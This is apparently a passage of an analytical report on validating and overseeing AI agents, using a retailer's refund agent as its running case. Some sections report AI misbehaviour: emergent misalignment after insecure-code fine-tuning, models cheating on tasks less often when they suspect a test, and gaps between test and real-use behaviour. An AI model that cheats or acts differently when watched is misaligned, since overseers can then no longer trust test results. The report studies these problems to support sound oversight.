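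Howe fixed his forecasting rule in advance and tested it on new kinds of model and data. He used two sets of ten new models, and the ability appeared in the predicted window for all ten models in the first set and nine in the second. He then designed an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for another reason. In ten runs where the ability could not form, the warning sign appeared every time. Also requiring a second signal removed all the false alarms.

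This method requires knowing which ability to look for and which mechanism comes before it. Howe limits his claim to small models and to abilities whose mechanism is already known. A developer that sets capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger safeguards) would need forecasts for much larger models and much less clearly defined abilities.

Chance also limits forecasts made before training begins. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, models of the same size learned the same task at very different times. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models were therefore more likely to learn the task, but size didn't determine when they would learn it.

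### What matters to a deployer

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly on a finer one. The answer makes little practical difference to the retailer, because a payment or a script either succeeds or fails. An agent that goes from completing a 30-step job 4% of the time to completing it 74% of the time poses a different kind of risk, even if its accuracy on each step improved smoothly.

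Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is still useful because partial scores can give early warning. At 90% accuracy per step, the agent fails the whole 30-step job 96% of the time, so a retailer that records only failures may decide that the agent can't do the job. Counting correct steps would show that the agent gets 27 of the 30 right on average.

The retailer mostly needs to know whether the agent can now do something consequential that the last assessment did not cover. This depends on the assessment as much as on the model. An ability that the supplier predicted and announced may still catch the retailer unprepared, and testing the new version before switching may prevent trouble even from an ability that surprised researchers.

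This makes every ability "new" to an organisation that never checks anything, but in such cases the organisation is at fault rather than the technology. The word "emergent" tends to obscure the difference between an ability that nobody assessed and one that nobody could have assessed.

### The refund agent after an update

Suppose that after an update the refund agent can write and run scripts on the order database. The new model may be able to write working scripts when the old one could not. Or the old model could already write them and the update added a tool that runs them, in which case the ability was latent. Or the tool may have been there all along, but the old model used it too badly for anyone to notice.

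If the supplier still offers the old model, the retailer can test it with the new tool. Success would show that the ability was latent. If the old model fails, the ability probably came with the new one, but that alone would not make it emergent. Models have written code for years, so the retailer and its supplier could have predicted the ability.

The danger is the same in each case. The retailer's maximum daily loss of 400,000 euros assumed only 2,000 requests. An agent that can write to the order database might create more requests, each below the 200-euro limit, and the payment system would treat them as genuine. The approval's assumption about the number of requests would no longer hold after the update, even though the payment rule had not changed. The retailer can prevent this by giving the agent read-only access to the database, without first settling whether the ability is emergent.

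### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can sometimes cause broad bad behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, the broader effect did not appear.

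This fits none of the definitions based on model size, because the model stayed the same size. It is also doubtful that the model gained an ability, since it could presumably have written hostile text before and now does so more readily. Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that risks might emerge as abilities do, and gave inadvertent deception as a possible example.

The case matters to any deployer that trains a model further on its own data. For example, the retailer might train its agent on past decisions in which staff wrongly turned down valid claims. It would test whether the agent now handled claims as intended, but it would also have to check whether the agent had become less honest with customers about other things, which a test of claims handling alone could miss.

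### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the joint statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, a move that had been several years away.

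There had been signs of this in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks that researchers had found with one of its models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. The next day, a comment on Willison's blog (2026) referred to the arrival of a "massive new public cryptanalysis capability".

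The announcement gives no scores for smaller or earlier models, so it doesn't show that the ability was absent before or that it arrived in a jump. The July results suggest that at least part of the ability was developing in public view. But the new dates are good evidence that it was surprising relative to an earlier assessment. The two companies knew more about these models than anyone else and had planned on several more years.

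The case also shows that an organisation's last assessment can go out of date because of a model it doesn't use, a kind of exposure that premise 2 leaves out. The retailer's refund agent did not change in December, but the retailer now has reason to ask its suppliers when they will replace the cryptography that protects its customers' data.

### How far premise 2 holds

Premise 2 is true as worded, mostly because what an agent can do changes after an organisation approves it. These changes come from new model versions, tools, prompts and other people's agents, and would still happen if every ability improved smoothly rather than in sudden jumps.

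A stronger version, that important abilities appear without any possible warning, has much weaker support. Many of the famous examples depend on pass-or-fail scoring, and the best evidence for real jumps comes from small models. Researchers can forecast some benchmark scores and, in small models, the timing of particular abilities. Nobody has shown they can forecast an ability they haven't thought to look for, so some surprises will remain.

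What the retailer can do about a new ability depends on where the ability comes from. The retailer decides which tools and permissions its agent has, so it can assess changes to them before they take effect. For a new model, the retailer depends on the supplier. It cannot control how customers word their messages or which agents they send, so for those it has to rely on limits that hold whatever its own agent turns out to be able to do.

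## Deployment pace and assessment time

Premise 3 of the argument is that new versions spread faster than organisations can assess them. The premise conflates how often suppliers change their models, how fast AI use spreads, and how fast organisations let AI systems act without approval. Frequent releases make assessments go out of date sooner, wider use means more systems to assess, and giving systems more authority makes each mistake more serious.

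### How often suppliers change models

OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model about every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. But the retailer only has to keep up with the model its agent runs on. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so a customer using Opus got a new version after 57 days and the next one 60 days later.

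*Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, whose platform software teams use to run websites and reach AI models. A model there has a "half-life" of six weeks, and most AI traffic goes to models less than two months old. Software teams can often change models easily, so banks and hospitals probably switch models more slowly.

Choosing between models is itself a burden. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models in the first week of September 2026. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, describes managers spending a lot of time comparing prices and abilities. In it, the head of one AI start-up calls "model fatigue" a real problem.

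### How fast use spreads

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a national sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. The share among retailers was lower, at around 14% in May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

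Earlier Census figures are not comparable because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. It then began asking about AI used in any business function. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that this change raised the measured rate from about 10% to about 18%. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The October figures above use the older wording.

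Gallup asks employees instead of businesses. The figures below come from Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*, and from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 16% |

Some estimates of AI adoption are much higher than the Census figure, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains why. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp, which handles business spending, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its sample paid for AI in September, but a payment doesn't show that anyone used the product. The Census figure is the best guide to US businesses in general.

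### How fast systems get authority to act

There is much less evidence on how much authority organisations give AI systems. The Census survey does not distinguish a shop whose staff use AI to draft advertisements from one whose AI agent pays refunds.

*The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), by the research and advisory firm Forrester, reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have agents in meaningful production beyond chatbots with a few agent-like features. Forrester also describes agents that run for days or months, so the technology allows more than most organisations are using. Organisations therefore seem much slower to give AI authority than to start using it. The pace at which an agent gains authority is also the one a deployer controls most directly, because the deployer sets the agent's permissions.

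### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is that law and institutions change more slowly than technology. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change only incrementally. The same can happen inside a company. If the retailer's risk committee meets every three months and the model changes every two, some versions will be introduced and replaced between meetings.

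David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. Before launch, for example, the retailer can easily keep its refund staff, but it has little evidence that it will need them. A year later it may find a serious fault in the agent, but by then the staff will have left and other software will depend on the agent's decisions.

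Faster assessment helps with the pacing problem but helps less with the Collingridge dilemma, because some harms show up only after months of real use. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. The retailer could follow this advice by keeping enough trained staff to take over if it has to switch the agent off.

### The arithmetic of assessment

Suppose the supplier releases a new version every eight weeks and the retailer needs six weeks to assess it. If the retailer adopts each version on the day of release, it runs an unassessed version for six weeks out of every eight. At 2,000 requests a day, an unassessed agent would handle 84,000 of the 112,000 requests in each cycle. If the retailer waits until it has assessed each version, it never runs an unassessed one, but it gets every improvement six weeks late.

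If assessment takes *a* weeks and the supplier releases a new version every *r* weeks, an organisation that switches immediately will be using an unassessed version for *a*/*r* of the time, up to 100%.

If assessment takes longer than the interval between releases, each version is superseded before the retailer finishes assessing it. With a 12-week assessment, a retailer that switches immediately always runs an unassessed version. If it waits and assesses every version in order, it approves the first 12 weeks after that version's release, the second 16 weeks after its release and the sixth 32 weeks after. It can stop the delay from growing by starting each assessment on the newest version available and skipping any in between, in which case versions are 12 or 16 weeks old when approved. A second team would let it assess every version without the delay growing, but each approval would still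 come 12 weeks after release.

Release dates are public, so documented intervals can replace the assumed eight weeks. Companies rarely publish how long they take to assess an update, so the assessment times below remain assumptions. The middle column uses the average gap between the three Opus releases, 58.5 days. The last column is for a company that switches to each new major model from OpenAI or Anthropic, which means switching every 18 days.

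| Assessment time | Unassessed, staying with Opus | Unassessed, always using the newest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 12% | 39% |
| 2 weeks | 24% | 78% |
| 6 weeks | 72% | 100% |
| 12 weeks | 100% | 100% |

A company that keeps changing suppliers therefore needs a much faster assessment than one that stays with a single line of models.

These percentages overstate the retailer's ignorance because they count a version as unassessed until the last day of testing. Much of what the retailer learned about the old version may still apply, and the first few days of tests may reveal the worst faults. The percentages are best read as the share of time when testing is unfinished.

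### Unannounced updates and unapproved tools

The calculation holds only if the retailer knows when a new version arrives. If the supplier replaces the model under the same name without notice, the retailer starts using the new version immediately, without having decided to.

The retailer may notice a change from its own monitoring. Suppose an unannounced update raises the agent's error rate from 1% to 3%. The retailer checks 100 random cases a day and investigates if it finds five or more errors. At the old error rate, it would find that many by chance about once in ten months. At the new rate, it would do so on about 18% of days, so it would notice after five or six days on average. By then the agent would have made more than 200 extra mistakes. This check also misses any new ability the agent has not yet used. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes would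 deal with both problems, if the supplier offers one.

Employees can also use tools that nobody has assessed. In August 2026, 53% of US employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 49% said their organisation had integrated it. So at least 4% of employees use AI at work without knowing of any official adoption. The true figure is probably higher, because many people whose employers have adopted AI don't use it. Gallup didn't ask whether employers allowed the tools, so these figures don't measure rule-breaking.

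Pinsent Masons and Mozaic describe an "illusion of control" in which AI enters workflows faster than managers realise, sometimes because the company has encouraged staff to experiment. At the retailer, an employee who reviews refunds above 200 euros might paste each customer's message into a personal chatbot and follow its advice, so the human check on large refunds would depend on a model the retailer had not chosen.

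### The case that there is time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will affect society gradually, over decades. They separate the invention of AI methods from product development, the decision to use those products, and their spread through society. Each step has its own speed limit, so a rapid series of new models need not rapidly change how organisations work.

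Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason, they say, because testers find it hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every setting. A tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Regulators add to the delay by requiring evidence before they allow high-risk uses.

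Outside such areas, organisations still have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. But the guide concedes that new abilities now reach users instantly, so people no longer have the time that slow delivery once gave them before they had to decide whether to adopt a technology.

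### What the 2026 data show

Much of the 2026 evidence suggests that firms still make limited use of AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 69% of firms used AI, but executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 57% of US firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

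Businesses have also become better at predicting how quickly they will adopt AI, which gives them time to prepare for it. TechInformed reports that in late 2025 just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and that just over 21% did so in the second quarter of 2026.

The figures for high-stakes sectors fit less well. AI use in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied, and remained above the national rate. In finance and insurance it was 33.9% in May, though the U.S. Census Bureau found no significant change there since December. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk fields, and the Census figures would count a clinic that uses AI only to transcribe notes. The data are therefore evidence against the idea that high-stakes sectors are slow to use AI. These sectors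 may still be slow to let it make high-stakes decisions, and Forrester's finding that few companies have agents in real production supports this.

Even so, slow adoption elsewhere gives the retailer no extra time. It has already let an agent pay refunds, and its supplier will ship the next release on the same date whether 14% or 90% of retailers use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends partly on regulators and cautious professionals who hold back risky uses. No regulator has to approve a refund agent the way a medical regulator must approve a device before sale, so the retailer has to impose any such delay.

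Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast could also fail. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself. 新智元 cites an Anthropic report in which the share of AI research and development work that Claude could lead independently rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That increase could make releases still more frequent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that better models do not remove the legal and organisational obstacles to using them.

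Premise 3 is therefore too broad as a claim about the whole economy, but it describes a serious problem for organisations that have already given an agent authority and accept new models on release.

### Faster assessment or slower deployment

If a new version is released every eight weeks and the retailer switches to it immediately, cutting the assessment from six weeks to two reduces the share of time it runs an unassessed version from 75% to 25%. To speed up assessment, the retailer could automatically run a standard set of refund requests on every new version and leave its experts to examine whatever has changed. Forrester recommends monitoring that runs alongside the agent, because quarterly reviews are too slow.

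But some assessment time is hard to remove. If customers have 30 days to dispute a refusal, the retailer needs more than 30 days to find out how many of the agent's refusals they disputed. A test that leaves out these disputes is faster only because it covers less.

Slower deployment gives the retailer that time and can save work. If the retailer adopts every second version, its testers are busy for six weeks out of 16 instead of six out of eight. However, it keeps using an older model for longer, which may be less accurate and more expensive. Opus 5.5, for example, was 40% cheaper than its predecessor. The retailer also needs the supplier to keep the old version available, and it may have to switch early if that version has a security flaw. A deployer can delay its own switch without waiting for a law, though some lawmakers want to slow releases for everyone.

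The retailer can decide separately when to adopt a new version of the model and when to give it authority to pay. It could let the new version propose decisions from the first day, have employees approve each one, and restore the agent's authority to pay when the assessment is complete. This would require enough employees to review 2,000 requests a day for six weeks. A cheaper option is to let the old version keep making the decisions while the new one processes copies of the same requests without being able to pay. Employees would then review only the cases where the two versions disagree and a sample of the rest.

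Forrester similarly advises companies to start agents on limited tasks, with approval steps and a way to undo their actions, and to give them more autonomy only when the controls have proved effective. Immediate switching with good monitoring may be enough for a password reset, where mistakes are easy to undo, but the retailer has good reason to wait on payments because it may never recover money that the agent wrongly pays out.

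## What validation can establish

Waiting for an assessment makes sense only if the assessment can show something useful. Whoever approves the refund agent wants to know how often it will wrongly pay or refuse a refund, and whether it might do something nobody intended. Tests can establish an upper bound on the error rate, although establishing a low one takes far more tests than most people expect. Tests provide much weaker evidence about unintended behaviour.

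### Validation, verification and benchmarking

Engineers validate a system by checking whether it is fit for its purpose, and verify it by checking whether it meets its specification. The retailer can verify its payment rule, because a programmer can read the code and a tester can submit refunds of 199.99, 200.00 and 200.01 euros. Nobody has written a specification for reading a customer's complaint fairly, so the retailer can't verify the model's judgement in the same way.

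A system can also pass verification and still be unfit for its purpose. If the retailer's refund policy doesn't cover gifts, an agent that follows it perfectly may turn away everyone who returns a gift without a receipt.

Benchmarking means running a system on a standard set of tasks, usually to compare it with others. A good score on the airline tasks in τ-bench is some evidence about a refund agent, but those tasks use an airline's policy and customers. Monitoring means watching the system in use. It contributes to validation, but it provides evidence only after the agent has dealt with real customers. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly separates audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident.

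### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails on a share *p* of requests, and each test is independent of the others. The probability that *n* tests in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any failure rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is therefore the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

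After passing all 300 tests, the agent could still have a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 20 wrong decisions a day, or 7,300 a year. The "95%" describes how often the method works. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty.

| To show a failure rate below | Clean trials needed | Failures at that rate, on 2,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 200 a day |
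| 1 in 100 | 300 | 20 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 every five days |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the retailer would then need about 475 tests to show a failure rate below 1%. After correcting the fault, it needs new test cases rather than the same 300, because its engineers have now adjusted the agent to pass those.

Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right. If that takes an employee three minutes per answer, checking 30,000 trials takes 1,500 hours, or about 40 working weeks. Comparing the agent's answers with past staff decisions is faster, but some of those decisions were wrong.

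*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how little a perfect score can prove. One agent solved all 39 tasks in a test of scientific computing, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still reached down to 91%. The rule of three gives a lower bound of about 92%. The paper's figure is slightly lower because it uses a two-sided interval and a different formula.

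### Failure targets in aviation and industry

The acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences of a failure. Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Manufacturers instead duplicate critical parts, analyse how each part could fail and follow strict development procedures, and they use tests as supporting evidence.

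IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics in industry, defines four safety levels. For a protective function that operates rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, the lowest level requires a probability of failure below 1 in 10 each time it has to act, and the highest requires one below 1 in 10,000. These limits match the rows of the table, so 300 clean trials would meet the limit for the second level and 30,000 the limit for the fourth. But the standard also regulates design and development, and a shutdown system is normally a backup that acts only when something else has gone wrong, whereas the refund agent acts on every request.

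On the other hand, a wrong refund costs the retailer at most 200 euros. At a failure rate of 1%, the retailer would lose no more than 4,000 euros a day, which it might reasonably accept. The same rate would be intolerable in an agent that could delete customers' accounts.

### Independence and representative cases

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that the test cases resemble real use. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

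Suppose the retailer writes 30 test requests and runs each one ten times. If the agent always responds to a given request in the same way, the repeats add no information about how it handles other requests. The retailer then effectively has 30 trials instead of 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 10% instead of 1%. Real agents are neither perfectly consistent nor completely random, so the true limit lies somewhere between the two. Repeated runs are useful for measuring consistency, but they are a poor substitute for testing more requests.

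A random sample can also miss rare kinds of request. If one request in 500 concerns a product that the manufacturer has recalled, the retailer gets four of them a day, and a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of including none. The agent could get every one wrong and its overall error rate could still be within the 1% limit. The retailer therefore has to look for rare kinds of request and test them separately.

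The mix of requests also changes. A sample from July will include few gift returns. If gift returns make up 15% of requests in January and the agent gets half of them wrong, it will make 150 mistakes a day on gift returns alone, even though it did well in July. Browne and Bailey argue that justified confidence in a military AI system may take thousands of test cases and can never be complete.

A failure rate measured on ordinary customers is a poor guide to how often an AI agent will fail once someone starts looking for failures. If one wording in 10,000 makes the agent fail, whoever finds it can use it every day and post it online.

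### Faulty and saturated benchmarks

Accuracy on a benchmark saturates when the best systems score too close to the maximum to be statistically distinguishable. Nadgir and colleagues studied what happens after saturation using CORE-Bench Hard, 45 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data.

They used a language model to search the agents' logs for suspicious steps, then checked the results by hand. They found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong reference answers and problems that no agent could solve. Another 20 findings concerned tasks with shortcuts. In some of these tasks, an agent could read the answer from a file of existing results without running the code. Such faults had been hard to spot earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them. Anyone who chose an agent using the early scores relied on a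 test with faults that nobody yet knew about.

The high scores are still informative. After Nadgir and colleagues corrected the benchmark, the best agents scored close to 100% again. They did about equally well on 19 new tasks, most of them from fields the original had not covered, such as physics and engineering. These results are good evidence of real ability, although with only 19 tasks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 83%.

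Saturation is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a model cannot do, because evaluators have to rely on expert judgement once the hard tasks run out. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated before could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. METR still judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend and probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on earlier models, information from Anthropic and weaknesses it had seen in the tests.

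### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often recognise an evaluation and speculate about what it is testing. This awareness weakens a test only if it changes how the model behaves.

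Anthropic has looked in models' internal activity for signs that suspicion of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reveals little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of suspicion.

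Another blogger, peralice (2026), measured the effect in one case in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Given a tempting chance to cheat on a task, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

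Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose for the test made them worse.

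These results may be compatible, because the sentence in peralice's experiment mentioned a benchmark of behaviour and so also hinted at what the test measured. If models respond mainly to cues about what a tester wants, test results could be too flattering or too harsh, and the retailer would not know which. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limitation of the company's safety case, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

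All this evidence comes from safety tests and tasks that invited cheating, not from routine refund decisions. The retailer can still take a simple precaution by testing with copies of real requests, including their typos, because invented requests are easier to recognise as tests. It can then compare the agent's test results with its results in use.

### What the supplier knows

The retailer cannot see the supplier's own test results or the model's training data. If the supplier advertises a benchmark score, the retailer cannot check whether the benchmark questions were in that data.

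Even specialist evaluators have trouble getting this information. For its September observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had API access to the model, a questionnaire that Anthropic completed and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. For a broader picture, METR refers readers to its more recent assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

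Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because some of the most serious risks arise while the developer is using the model internally, and many depend on the procedures and controls around it. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, and it has an interest in this because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself. Some developers have begun to agree to closer access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week trial in which the evaluator's staff will work at OpenAI and review the company's internal alignment tests.

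A retailer that rents a model is unlikely to get anything similar. It may be able to negotiate a contract, and Browne and Bailey recommend terms on performance and data rights so that a buyer is not left with a model it can't inspect or update. The retailer also has years of its own refund cases, which the supplier lacks. These cases have probably never appeared in a public benchmark, and they are better evidence of whether the model suits this job than any general score.

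### Narrowing what needs validation

The usual reply to all these limitations is that an organisation can narrow what it has to prove. The retailer only has to show that one agent handles certain refunds well enough, within limits that other software enforces, and not that a model is reliable in general.

**Restricting the task.** Suppose the agent handles only undamaged goods that customers return within 30 days, and these make up 1,400 of the 2,000 daily requests. Passing 300 tests without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1%. But the retailer can now list most of the situations the agent will face, so its test cases are more likely to be representative. Ordinary software should sort the requests where possible, for example by order date. If the agent itself decides which requests qualify, the retailer has to validate that decision too.

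**Limiting permissions.** If the retailer lowers the agent's payment limit from 200 to 50 euros per request, the most the agent can wrongly pay out on 2,000 requests a day falls from 400,000 to 100,000 euros. This holds however badly the agent behaves, as long as the payment system works, which engineers can verify. The retailer can therefore replace some of the statistical evidence it would need about the model with a check on conventional code. The limit doesn't help customers whose valid claims the agent refuses.

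The software around a model can affect an agent's performance as much as the model does. In Nadgir and colleagues' corrected benchmark, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks running in OpenAI's Codex CLI but 51% in another program, CORE-Agent. Yet CORE-Agent also produced the only perfect score, with Claude Opus 4.6. A retailer that tests a model in one program and deploys it in another therefore learns little about how the agent will perform for its customers.

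*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* proposes an index that also covers the organisation. The index scores an agent from 0 to 100 in four areas: behaviour in tests; the quality of its instructions, tools and information; compliance; and governance. The total is the geometric mean of the four scores, so one weak area lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 95, 95, 95 and 20, for example, give a total of 64 instead of 76. Missing evidence and certain faults, such as a critical safety failure, block release whatever the total. The author works for ProofAgent.ai, which develops the index. The blocking rules are probably more useful than the total, because the retailer can't work out from a score of 64 how many customers will get a wrong answer.

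**Testing in use.** If employees check 100 random decisions a day, they will have checked 5,600 by the time the next version arrives eight weeks later. If they find no errors, the retailer can conclude that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,900. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 300 days, during which the supplier would replace the model five times. Frequent releases therefore limit how much evidence the retailer can collect about any one version, unless it checks more decisions a day or keeps the old version for longer.

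Sampling works much better for ordinary error rates. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, employees should find about 56 errors in those eight weeks, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.75% and 1.3%. They would also see what kinds of mistake the agent makes. Developers also combine methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains the limits of each.

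Narrowing what the agent may do leaves more work for employees. It works well for refunds, where the retailer can list the permitted actions and cap the loss, but less well for an agent that is useful only because it can handle unfamiliar tasks with many tools.

### Changes approved in advance

Even a narrow validation goes out of date when the agent changes. Medical regulators have had to deal with this because makers of AI devices want to improve them after approval, and reviewing each improvement in full would be slow. In the United States, the FDA lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device.

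FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make,
- the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new submission for each. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) wrote that the first final version of the guidance, issued in December 2024, allows changes that the FDA has "pre-authorized", but that only some types of change are suitable.

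The retailer could write a similar plan for its refund agent. Under it, the retailer might accept any new version of the same model that makes no more errors than the old one on 3,000 recent requests, provided the agent's tools and permissions stay the same. Any other change would need a fresh assessment. Most updates would then go through quickly, on terms the retailer had set before there was pressure to switch.

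The arrangement would be weaker than the FDA's in two respects. Unlike a device maker, the retailer doesn't control when its model changes, so the plan works only if the supplier gives notice and lets it keep using the old version during the tests. The retailer would also approve its own plan unless it brought in an independent reviewer, whereas the FDA reviews a device maker's plan.

A plan of this kind cannot validate an ability that nobody foresaw, because whoever writes it has to describe each change, choose a test for it and assess its impact. Requiring a new review for anything outside the plan helps only if someone notices that the agent has gone outside it. A planned change, such as a new model version, may also bring an unplanned ability. Suppose the new version passes all 3,000 refund tests and can also write scripts that create orders. None of the tests calls for such a script,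 so the retailer would approve the version without discovering that ability.

The retailer could add an open-ended trial to the plan, in which it runs the new version on a copy of its systems, gives the agent difficult requests and records every action the old version never took. This would reveal the scripts if the agent wrote any during the trial. To guard against abilities that stayed hidden, the retailer would have to rely on limits such as read-only access to the order database, which work even if no one discovers those abilities.

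## Bank supervision as a test case

Premise 4 is that organisations' current methods of validation, human oversight and accountability cannot absorb systems that vary and change. Banks are a demanding test because they had the most developed rules for checking models long before they used language models. A bank might use one mathematical model to estimate how likely a borrower is to default and another to value a bond that rarely trades. Model risk management means documenting such models, having independent people check them, and monitoring them in use. In April 2026 US regulators rewrote their guidance on model risk management and left out the kinds of AI that premise 4 is about.

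### The 2011 guidance

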